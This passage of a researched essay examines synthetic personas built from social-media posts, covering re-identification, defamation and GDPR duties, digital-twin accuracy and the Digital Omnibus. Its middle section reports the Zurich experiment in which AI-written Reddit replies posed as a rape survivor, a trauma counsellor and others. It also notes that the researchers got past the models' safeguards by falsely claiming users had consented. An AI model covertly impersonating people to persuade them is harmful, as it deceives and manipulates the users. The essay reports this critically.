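| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 22.2% |

Inventing details clearly helped, since even the worst figure is well under half of 81%. But guessing at random among the 132 influencers would be right less than 1% of the time, and always naming the most prolific one about 5% of the time. After a post passes through a language model told to write like Hemingway, its author can still be identified in roughly one case in five.

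The attack had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The program only had to choose among 132 people, it had been trained on their other posts, and influencers write in a consistent style because they are promoting a brand. But it had to identify the author from a single post, and half of the original posts had 14 words or fewer. Someone with a whole profile has the gist of hundreds of posts.

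Tari and Iamnitchi found that versions of posts closer to the originals were generally easier to trace to their authors. Gemini's imitations covered the most topics from the real posts and also exposed the most authors. Its rewriting in a famous author's style protected people better but changed the mood. Only 41% of the cheerful posts still read as cheerful after this rewriting, compared with 89% after imitation. That would be a serious flaw in a personality dataset, where someone might infer neuroticism from gloomy writing.

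They also point out that an invented copy can bring back a post its author has deleted. In countries that punish people for what they write online, the author could be in danger if someone traced the copy back to them.

A language model wrote SYNTHIA's stories and Hu and colleagues' summaries, so writing style matters less, but the facts in them could still identify the person. The attack by Lermen and colleagues starts by summarizing each person's posts, which a profile builder has already done. The invented quarter of a SYNTHIA story would make matching harder, though perhaps not by much, since the attack on the Netflix data tolerated errors in two of eight ratings, also a quarter. However, claims like "loves art" narrow the search much less than a film rating with a date.

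In the closest test, by Wen and Li, the best models named about half of the real people behind the made-up interviews. Those people had revealed their identity in public, so the rate for ordinary Bluesky users is probably lower. Rahimzadeh and colleagues could measure that rate, since they know which accounts they started from.

### A new fiction or a distorted record

One argument for regarding the result as fiction is that Claire does not exist. She has a different name, childhood and marital history from Joan, who might read the whole story without recognising herself. Readers cannot rely on any particular detail. SYNTHIA is meant for simulating populations, and a survey researcher who questions 3,000 of these characters has no interest in who Joan is.

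On the other side, Claire's story depends on Joan as it depends on nobody else. If Joan had written about sailing, Claire would sail. The builders also judge a profile by how closely it matches the person it came from, which makes it hard to maintain that the profile is about nobody. F rises with every claim that Joan's posts support, and Lei and colleagues throw out profiles that stray too far. In one of HumanLLM's tests, a model reads a customer's profile and past purchases and picks the customer's next purchase from 20 products. The trained models chose what the real customer bought about a third of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

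A profile with invented details is still about the person it was built from, just as a credit report with a wrong address is still about its subject. Suppose a colleague works out that Claire is Joan. About 15 of the story's 20 claims would be true, but the colleague could not tell which ones were false. Joan would have true facts about her exposed and would also have to deny the false ones, perhaps including the divorce. The invented details make it less likely that anyone will identify her, but they add to the harm if someone does.

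If a novelist read Joan's comments and wrote a book about a beekeeping nurse with a brother who drinks, few people would say the novelist needed her consent. Joan might still feel exposed, because friends could recognise her from those details even if the heroine had a different name. So changing the name is not enough to prevent harm in a novel, and it is unlikely to be enough in a dataset.

Other differences count against the dataset. Readers of a novel expect invention, and the novelist is free to change anything that might hurt the person who inspired it, whereas SYNTHIA's builders treat departures from the posts as errors. Nobody gives a character in a novel an opinion survey and treats the answers as evidence about the public. A novelist also reads the comments and can consider how Joan would feel about the book, but nobody has to read most of Hu and colleagues' 160,409 profiles.

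A careful builder might work more like a therapist writing a composite case study. The therapist can combine several patients into one, so that no patient supplied the whole story, and change details that don't matter to the medical point. The therapist also knows the patients and can judge what their relatives would recognise. SYNTHIA and HumanLLM instead base each profile on one account and are meant to capture what is distinctive about it.

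Dataset builders could also combine several people into one profile. Hu and colleagues describe a step in which a model reads several similar profiles and writes new ones, though the prompts they print contain only one profile at a time. A profile based on five nurses would be much harder to trace to Joan, for the same reason that k-anonymity protects people. However, it might combine one nurse's anxiety with another's love of parties. That may not matter much to someone simulating a survey, but it would spoil a personality dataset, which is useful because it pairs a person's writing with that same person's traits.

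Whether a profile is still about a real person therefore seems to be a matter of degree, depending on how much of it came from one person and whether someone who knows that person or has their posts could identify them. Alex the Californian runner is fictional by any reasonable standard. Hu and colleagues' summary of the British mother is a record of her with two names changed. SYNTHIA's stories are closer to a record than to fiction, because about three quarters of their claims come from one account and the release includes that person's real connections. It is safer to handle such profiles like any other record with the name removed until a builder has tried and failed to trace them to real people.

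## When simulated profiles are taken for real people

If a colleague traces Claire's story back to Joan and believes the invented details, Joan is harmed. The harm is different when readers mistake a wholly invented person for a real one. No living person is misrepresented, but readers give their trust or sympathy to someone who doesn't exist, or treat that person's answers as evidence of what people think.

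### False facts about a real person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Holmen does have three sons and does come from Trondheim, the town in the story. According to noyb (2025), the Austrian privacy group that represents him, even the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. The true details made the story recognisably about him and would also make it easier to believe.

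ChatGPT has made similar mistakes about other people. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a journalist who had reported on court cases for years. The chatbot mixed him up with the cases he covered and presented him as a criminal. A profile built from posts could easily contain the same error. Joan wrote about her brother's drinking, and a model asked for her complete life story might wrongly attribute the drinking problem to her.

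In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU privacy law that Norway also applies, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data without delay. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the text and adjust the model, to limit what OpenAI may do with Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

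OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb's lawyers reply in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it fails to meet that duty. They also describe an earlier dispute over a public figure's date of birth, in which OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it for certain prompts. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and it has stopped repeating the story about Holmen, but noyb objects that the false information may still be in the system.

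noyb argued that Norway should decide the case because OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales and had no real say over the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission nevertheless took over as lead authority. In late November 2026, twenty months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the last entry in its log was from June 2025.

The outcome may depend on whether a statement a model made up counts as personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Jansen and Meyerdierks argue that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer to Holmen read like a news report. Claire's story is harder to classify, because its builders might call it fiction while researchers use it to describe a real kind of person.

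### Accuracy, defamation and false light

Someone in Holmen's position has three main legal claims, which differ mostly in what the person has to prove. Under the GDPR, people can ask whoever holds false data about them to correct or delete it, without having to show that anybody else saw it or that it harmed them. This suits Holmen, who typed the question himself and may have been the only person to read the answer.

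Defamation law varies by country, but a claim generally requires a statement that damages the claimant's reputation, identifies them and has reached at least one other person. In the United States, a private individual usually also has to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher was at least careless. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors. Such warnings can therefore help a defendant in a defamation case, although noyb considers them worthless under the GDPR.

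False light is a privacy claim that many US states recognise and some have rejected. It covers publicity that portrays a person falsely in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if it does not damage their reputation. The publisher must usually have known that the portrayal was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The portrayal must also reach the public at large, not just one colleague.

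A dataset builder who tells a model to invent details knows they are false, so the builder is more exposed than OpenAI on the question of knowledge. The builder would answer that Claire is fictional and that nobody was meant to recognise Joan in her. Joan would also struggle to call an invented divorce damaging or highly offensive, though she would have a stronger case over an invented addiction or criminal record. Most of what models add to life stories, such as childhoods and turning points, is too ordinary for either claim. The accuracy rule does not require damage or offensiveness, so it would cover these details if a regulator accepted that the story is about Joan.

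Correction is also easier in a dataset than in a chatbot, because Claire's story is text in a file and the builder can delete one sentence of it. Joan could ask the builder to remove the divorce without revealing whether she has ever married. As with other removals on request, though, she would first have to know about the story, and older copies would still contain the sentence.

### Invented people in a real forum

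r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with almost four million users, in which people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write replies there, to find out how well it could change people's minds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments.

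*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary of the study, describes the method. A program assigned each new post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies came from language models that saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case the program produced 16 drafts, a model chose the best in a knockout contest, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes, as a person might.

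| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, tailored to the poster's inferred traits | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, from the post alone | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on earlier successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The human comments used for comparison include many casual remarks, but the AI also did well against the forum's best debaters. Even the generic replies had a higher success rate than 96% of experienced users with at least 30 deltas. The figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that received a reply, because the researchers left out posts that were later deleted.

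Profiling the posters made almost no difference to how persuasive the replies were. If the 478 posts were split evenly, the personalised replies earned about 29 deltas and the generic ones about 27, a gap that chance could easily produce. To personalise replies, the researchers had inferred the ethnicity and politics of people who had not agreed to it.

Some of the bots also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers do not mention these identities in their summary, although the identities bear on its main result. A reader may be persuaded by a survivor's account because it sounds like experience, and the published rates do not separate replies that claimed such experience from replies that only argued.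 PC Gamer reports that, to get around the models' safeguards, the team falsely told the models that the posters had consented to the study and donated their data.

The researchers defended the study by arguing that earlier experiments on AI persuasion revealed little about how people respond in ordinary life, because most used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed. They also argued that malicious groups could run the same kind of operation without telling anyone, and that the public needs to know how well it would work. They said no forum user had raised the suspicion that AI wrote the comments, which they presented as a reason for platforms to develop ways of detecting AI-written comments. They added that a team member had read every comment before it was posted, to keep out harmful content, and that the university's ethics committee had approved the project. "We believe the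 benefits outweigh the risks," the researchers said, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and complained to the university. Their rules ban automated accounts and undisclosed AI. They pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test its models' persuasiveness without experimenting on anyone who had not consented, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university at first stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning. It later said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had done the research, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against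 Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the project morally and legally wrong and said that the company was considering legal action.

The researchers' strongest argument is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and a test on old discussions cannot measure whether a real person changes their mind. At most, this justifies hiding the AI. It does not justify having a bot pose as a rape survivor or profiling the posters without asking them. The people most obviously wronged are those who answered a stranger's account of trauma with their own, though real survivors and counsellors also lose something if readers start to doubt every such account.

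### Simulated answers as evidence about people

Researchers and companies also openly use simulated people in place of survey respondents. Readers who know the answers are simulated may still take them for what real people would have said. They are more likely to make this mistake with digital twins than with other simulated profiles, because each twin is supposed to represent a particular person.

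*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether digital twins answer as the real people do. The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on topics ranging from politics and privacy to luxury goods, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The researchers gave a language model, mainly GPT-4.1, each participant's earlier answers and had it answer the same new questions as that person. They then compared each twin with the person it simulated, using 164 outcomes registered in advance.

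They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and humans' answers across participants, which shows whether the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
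|---|---|---|
| No model, answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means that a twin was typically off by about one and a half points on a seven-point scale. Adding hundreds of answers about someone's personality, abilities and preferences made the model's predictions almost no more accurate than using 14 demographic facts alone. The answers did help it rank people, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Park and colleagues reported much better results for their interview-based twins, but they calculated the correlation across questions for each participant. A twin can score well on that measure by predicting agreement with statements that nearly everyone agrees with.

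The digital twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They showed more factual knowledge and more careful reasoning than the humans' answers, and were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. The twins' answers were also more positive about technology, rating algorithmic hiring more favourably and online targeting as less intrusive than their human counterparts did. A company that asked digital twins whether customers would mind being profiled would get a misleadingly reassuring answer.

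Part of the difficulty may be that people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues gave the same personal data to a conventional statistical program and let it learn from up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this program did after learning from about 180 people's answers, which makes them useful before anyone has run the survey. They were much worse at estimating the average answer, missing it by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten randomly chosen people.

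Newer models have not removed the problem. Peng and colleagues found that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4.1. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used the original Twin-2K-500 data to test whether twins show 16 well-known quirks of human judgement that the real participants had shown. The twins reproduced between 5 and 11, depending on the model. When asked whether to refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, about 45% of people typically refuse, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did in the models whose figures Zhang and Ma give. The twins predicted Big Five answers better when the model received information closely related to personality, so the results depend on the question as well as the model.

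### Sounding like one person

Matching a person's survey answers is different from sounding like that person to friends. Wellyanto and colleagues tested the latter with a game based on Alan Turing's imitation game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, one of whom the interrogator knows and the other of whom is pretending to be that person. With only humans playing, interrogators picked the right player in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing.

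The researchers then tested their program that imitates the lead author. Besides his message archive, it drew on his Big Five scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word account of his life. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, acted as interrogators. When the program competed with a friend imitating him, they chose the program in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose it in 7 of 20.

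Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The study therefore can't establish that the program imitates the author better than his friends do, or that he does better than the program. It does give some evidence that the program could pass as human, since 14 of the 20 friends said they had not suspected AI when the researchers asked them afterwards. The friends who noticed something odd mentioned repeated catchphrases and too many emojis. Strangers, who would not know how often he uses them, would probably be easier to fool.

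This experiment also relied on deception, but the friends had agreed to be in a study. An ethics board had approved keeping the AI secret until the end, when the researchers told everyone. This design gives up some of the realism the Zurich team wanted, because participants know they are playing a game, but nobody confides in a machine while believing they are helping a person in distress.

A convincing imitation could also combine both harms described at the start. If someone built a copy of Joan from her 600 comments and used it to write to her colleagues, the colleagues would mistake a program for a real person and attribute its invented statements to her. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their system needed no model training or special hardware. They suggest letting people have unauthorised copies of themselves removed through a procedure like the one for copyright complaints in the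 United States.

### Labels, sources and disclosure

The most direct way to prevent false beliefs about Joan is to label every attribute in a profile as disclosed, inferred or invented. A colleague who recognised Joan in Claire's story would then know not to believe the divorce. This is feasible, since SYNTHIA's builders checked 250 stories claim by claim. Each label has to stay beside its claim so that anyone who copies the record copies the label too.

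Labels have a serious drawback, however. Wen and Li tested defences on invented interviews and found that plausible false details make people harder to trace. Marking those details as false would let an attacker ignore them. Builders could give the labels only to approved researchers, but then nothing would stop other readers from believing the invented details. It would be better to leave these details out unless the purpose requires a complete life story.

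The label "inferred" is also of little use without the basis for the inference and its likely error. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that records poor conscientiousness because someone replies late to messages, when the person is caring for a relative. They want builders to state what they are modelling, from which data and with how much uncertainty, and to give people a way to dispute the result. They have not tested these proposals, which would do little about what they call a "shadow twin", a model of someone built without their knowledge.

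Links to the original text would let readers check claims. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a system in which a simulated customer answers only from real customers' posts. At each turn, it looks up relevant posts, links its claims to them, and declines to answer if it finds too little. Truss also proposes a "provenance card" listing the data's source, the model used, the number of people each persona is based on, and the topics the data do not cover. The 14 industry experts who tried the system liked the links, but Truss did not check whether the answers were correct. A real quotation can still be unrepresentative, and some of the experts worried about how to tell one person's opinion from a general pattern.

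In a public personality dataset, a link to the source would lead readers to Joan's account. The builder could keep the links private and let an independent auditor check a sample of claims against the posts. Readers still couldn't verify a particular sentence, but they would have an estimate of the error rate for the whole collection.

People who talk with a simulated person need to know it at the time. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend marking messages that a digital twin wrote or shaped, and keeping logs so that an investigator can later establish who or what sent them. Such rules can be ignored, as in the Zurich case, where r/changemyview already required disclosure and the researchers did not comply. The posters also cared that a program had read their history and guessed their ethnicity and politics before answering, and a notice that AI wrote the reply would not tell them this. A fuller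 notice would mention the profiling and let the person see the profile.

Readers of simulated survey results need to know that the respondents were artificial, how closely the same method has matched real people's answers to similar questions, and for which groups it was least accurate. Otherwise, a large number of simulated respondents can make a result look more reliable than it is. If their average is only about as accurate as the average from ten real people, a researcher who can survey a random sample of fifty will usually learn more by doing so.

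## What the law requires of those who collect trait data

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a program that scores people on the Big Five from what they write. It plans to download the public comments of 10,000 Reddit users, including Joan, replace their usernames with codes, have a language model assign trait scores, and train the program on the comments and scores.

If a social-media user lives in the EU, the GDPR applies to almost every step of building a dataset from their posts. It applies even to researchers in Boston, because it also covers those outside the EU who monitor the behaviour of people in it. If the user lives in California, privacy law may not cover their public comments at all.

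### Whether the comments are personal data

The GDPR protects any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not the information is public. People are identifiable if someone could trace them by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost and time. Joan's comments meet this test while they carry her username, and probably after it is removed, since anyone can paste one of her sentences into a search engine.

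Joan's trait scores are personal data as well. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that an examiner's remarks on a trainee accountant's exam paper were the trainee's personal data, because assessments of a person relate to that person. By the same reasoning, a neuroticism score of 70 is her personal data even though a program produced it, and even if it is wrong.

The codes may not solve the team's problem. The Court ruled on coded data in September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the agency that handles failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several people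 complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The Court ruled that a person's opinions relate to that person because they are closely linked to them. It also ruled that coded data may not be personal data in the hands of a recipient who cannot reasonably trace the authors. But the SRB could trace the authors, so it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could trace them too.

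The Lyon team is in the SRB's position because it downloaded the comments under usernames. It owes Joan the full set of duties even if it later deletes the list linking codes to names. A university that receives the coded file might claim to be in Deloitte's position, but Joan's comments are on the public web, and those sent to Deloitte were not. Lermen and colleagues identified the people behind many Hacker News accounts for only a few dollars per person. The ruling therefore helps a recipient of trait scores far more than a recipient of posts.

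### A legal ground

Anyone who uses personal data in the EU needs one of six legal grounds. A private company that scrapes posts can realistically choose between consent and "legitimate interests". Accepting Reddit's terms does not count as consent under the GDPR, just as logging in did not count as consent in the Iruda case.

The team will therefore probably claim legitimate interests, which involves a three-part test:

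- The team must have a lawful interest, which it can state clearly.
- It must need the data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way that works about as well.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the team's interest.

Commercial aims can pass the first part, as the Court confirmed in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. On the second part, the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. That makes the second part harder for the Lyon team to meet, because PagkataoKo's builders got posts and questionnaire scores from 3,128 people by asking them. The team would have to explain why it can't rely on volunteers, perhaps by showing that its program needs more people or a less skewed sample.

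The third part depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. Most of the Twitter users surveyed in 2016 did not know that researchers used tweets, and few would expect a personality score. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that whether a post is public is relevant but not decisive, and that regulators should also consider the person's relationship with the developer, where the data came from, and the safeguards. A team can improve its position by skipping sites that refuse scrapers, leaving out sensitive forums, and giving people time to object before training starts.

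Courts and regulators have reached different decisions about the collection of social-media data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. Meta had told these users about its plan and offered a form for objecting. In December 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined the company KASPR €240,000 for collecting contact details from LinkedIn, including details whose visibility members had restricted. Regulators in several countries also fined Clearview AI, which copied billions of public photographs to build a face-search tool.

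The Lyon team's case is somewhere in between. The team wants only public text, but it has no relationship with Joan and, unlike Meta, it aims to describe individuals. It could more easily defend a legitimate-interests claim if it deleted each person's scores after training.

### Sensitive traits, stated or inferred

The GDPR bans the use of certain kinds of data, including data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Personality is not on the list, but anyone who downloads years of a person's comments will almost certainly collect some data that is, such as the diagnoses that some Reddit users put in their flairs.

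Data also counts as sensitive when a sensitive fact can be inferred from it. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials declared their private interests, including the names of spouses and partners, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The Court held that publishing these names amounted to processing sensitive data because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from them. In October 2024 it added that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer.

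It is unsettled whether a neuroticism score is health data. Questionnaires measure neuroticism as an ordinary difference between people, and a high score is not a diagnosis. But the GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health, and someone could treat the score as a sign of anxiety or depression. The score is more likely to count as health data if the team advertises its program as a way to spot distress. Taken literally, the reasoning in C-184/20 would make almost any large collection of comments sensitive, because a determined reader can deduce someone's politics from most such collections. Regulators have not gone that far, but the team can't assume they won't.

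Scrapers most often cite the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". In a July 2023 case about Facebook, the Court limited this exception to data that people had clearly chosen to make accessible to everyone. A comment in an open Reddit forum probably qualifies. If Joan wrote there that she takes antidepressants, the team could rely on the exception for that statement.

The exception for data that people have made public themselves would not cover a diagnosis that the team worked out from Joan's other comments. In October 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court ruled that his mentioning his sexual orientation at a public event did not permit Facebook to use data about it gathered elsewhere to choose advertisements for him. The exception also does not cover Joan's comments about her brother's drinking, because he did not make it public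 himself. In an earlier Facebook case, the Court held that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set. The team should therefore filter out such comments during collection, not after the dataset is finished.

Even a valid exception only lifts the ban on sensitive data. The team still needs a legal ground.

### Notice, objection and erasure

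A team that gets someone's data from another source must tell that person within a month. The notice has to explain who holds the data, why, on what legal ground, where it came from and what rights the person has. The team can skip individual notices if they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then take other steps, such as publishing the information.

Poland's regulator read this exception narrowly in 2019, when it fined the company Bisnode about €220,000. Bisnode had copied the details of millions of business people from public registers. It emailed the roughly 90,000 whose addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, because letters would have cost too much. A Warsaw court later annulled the fine but agreed that Bisnode had to notify people whose businesses were still active.

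More than 12,000 of the people Bisnode emailed, about 13%, objected. Reddit users might respond differently, but a similar rate would mean about 1,300 objections among the Lyon team's 10,000 users, all from people who would have had no occasion to object if nobody had told them. The team would struggle to argue that sending 10,000 private messages is a disproportionate effort, though SYNTHIA's builders might succeed with that argument.

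If Joan objects, her reasons must relate to her own situation, such as that her patients might recognise her. The team must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. She can also ask for a copy of her data, including the scores, and have errors corrected. If the team no longer knows which code is hers, she can supply her username to help find her record.

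A user can have her data erased if the research team collected it unlawfully or if her objection to its use succeeds. The team must then tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A stronger version of this duty would have helped myPersonality's users. The team does not have to notify strangers who downloaded a public file.

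A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can sue for compensation.

### The research exceptions

The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, which would help a university working with PANDORA. They may refuse to erase data if doing so would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and they have a stronger claim that notifying each person would take disproportionate effort. A public university can often rely on its public task, rather than legitimate interests, as its legal ground.

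In return, researchers must apply safeguards. They must collect no more data than they need and use data that identify nobody if that is enough for their purpose. The research exception for sensitive data applies only where EU or national law provides for it. Germany, for example, allows research with sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interest substantially outweighs the person's.

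The law does not limit its research provisions to universities, so the Lyon company could try to qualify. The GDPR's main text does not define research, but a study of how personality shows in writing, with published results, would look like it. Training a scoring program for sale would be much harder to describe as research. A company that began with research and then used the same dataset for a product would need a new justification for the second use.

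### The trained model

In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB also answered the Irish regulator's question of whether an AI model trained on personal data is itself personal data. It said this depends on the model. A developer can call a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's training data from it, or of obtaining the data by asking it questions, is insignificant for every person concerned. The developer has to document this, for example with the results of attacks on the model.

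A program that turns text into five scores may well pass this test, because it doesn't need to retain anyone's comments. A digital twin of Joan can't pass, because its purpose is to provide information about her. Cho and Cheong's list of 128 numbers for each person would probably fail too, at least when held by someone who knows whose numbers they are.

The Board also considered models that were trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, the breach can make later use unlawful too, and a company that buys the model should check how the seller trained it. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. Regulators can order a developer to erase the unlawfully used data or, depending on the case, the whole dataset or the model itself. Such an order would be the European counterpart of the US order against Cambridge Analytica.

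Even if the model is anonymous, the team still has duties under the GDPR when it uses the model. Each time the team scores a stranger, it creates new personal data and needs a legal basis for doing so. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which lenders relied heavily. The GDPR generally forbids such decisions without explicit consent, a contract that requires them or a law that allows them. If the team sells scores and employers reject applicants largely because of them, both the team and the employers may be breaking this rule.

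### The Digital Omnibus

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendments will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on a text. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026).

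According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission's stated aim is to simplify the rules and make the EU more competitive without weakening protection. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving for businesses at €5 billion by 2029. The Commission said it was taking the SRB ruling into account in its treatment of coded data.

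Its new definition went further than the ruling in one respect. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EU's data protection authorities objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. They also opposed letting the Commission decide which coded data no longer count as personal. EDRi's *Omnibus Table GDPR* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, likewise argued for leaving such questions to the data protection authorities.

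On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a position that keeps the present definition. A new article on pseudonymisation would still treat coded data as not personal for a recipient who cannot trace anyone. But Cornelißen explains that the GDPR applies again if that recipient passes the data to someone who can. Suppose a university gets the Lyon team's coded trait scores without the key and wants to put them online. Under the Commission's text it could argue that the GDPR does not apply to it, while under the Council's it would have to ask whether anyone who might download the file could identify Joan.

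The two institutions are closer on AI training. Both would write into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The Council rejected this provision in an April draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but it was back by October. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology.

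Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany wanted better protection for trade secrets. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that it also wanted an assessment of what the changes to the cookie rules would do. Its complaints had little to do with privacy.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb argues that using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, even for posts written decades ago and for people who have never used an AI company's products. It calls this "digital expropriation". It adds that the promised safeguards only repeat duties companies already have, and that the change would mainly benefit the large US firms that hold the most data.

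noyb's claim that use would be automatically lawful is probably too strong. Cornelißen reads the new article as leaving the balancing test in place, because the legal ground it refers to includes that test. The Council's June draft said explicitly that all the other conditions still applied. noyb's view of the direction of the change is better supported. Once the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, a regulator who wants to stop a company has to win on necessity or the balancing test, and companies will cite the article in every dispute.

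For the Lyon team, the versions compare as follows:

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for training | Legitimate interests, open to dispute | Legitimate interests, named in the law and subject to balancing | The same |
| Coded scores sent to a partner who cannot trace anyone | May not be personal data for the partner | Not personal data, whoever might get them next | Not personal data until they reach someone who can trace people |
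| Joan's right to object | She has to give reasons | She needs no reasons | The existing right, whatever the legal ground |
| Stray health details in comments | Banned without an exception | Allowed if incidental, with a duty to remove them | The same, with added safeguards |

The third row comes partly from Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, which describes an unconditional right to object in the Commission's version. The Council's text would protect Joan less here, because its June draft treated an unconditional right only as one factor that would help a company pass the balancing test. The draft also mentioned respect for technical signals against AI use, benefits to society such as removing bias, and what people expect given their relationship with the company. Joan has no relationship with the Lyon team, so the team could still fail the test.

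The exception for stray sensitive data would also not cover a team that seeks out such data, for example by labelling users by diagnosis or political opinion. Under the Council's position, the exception applies only to sensitive data left in the training set unintentionally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

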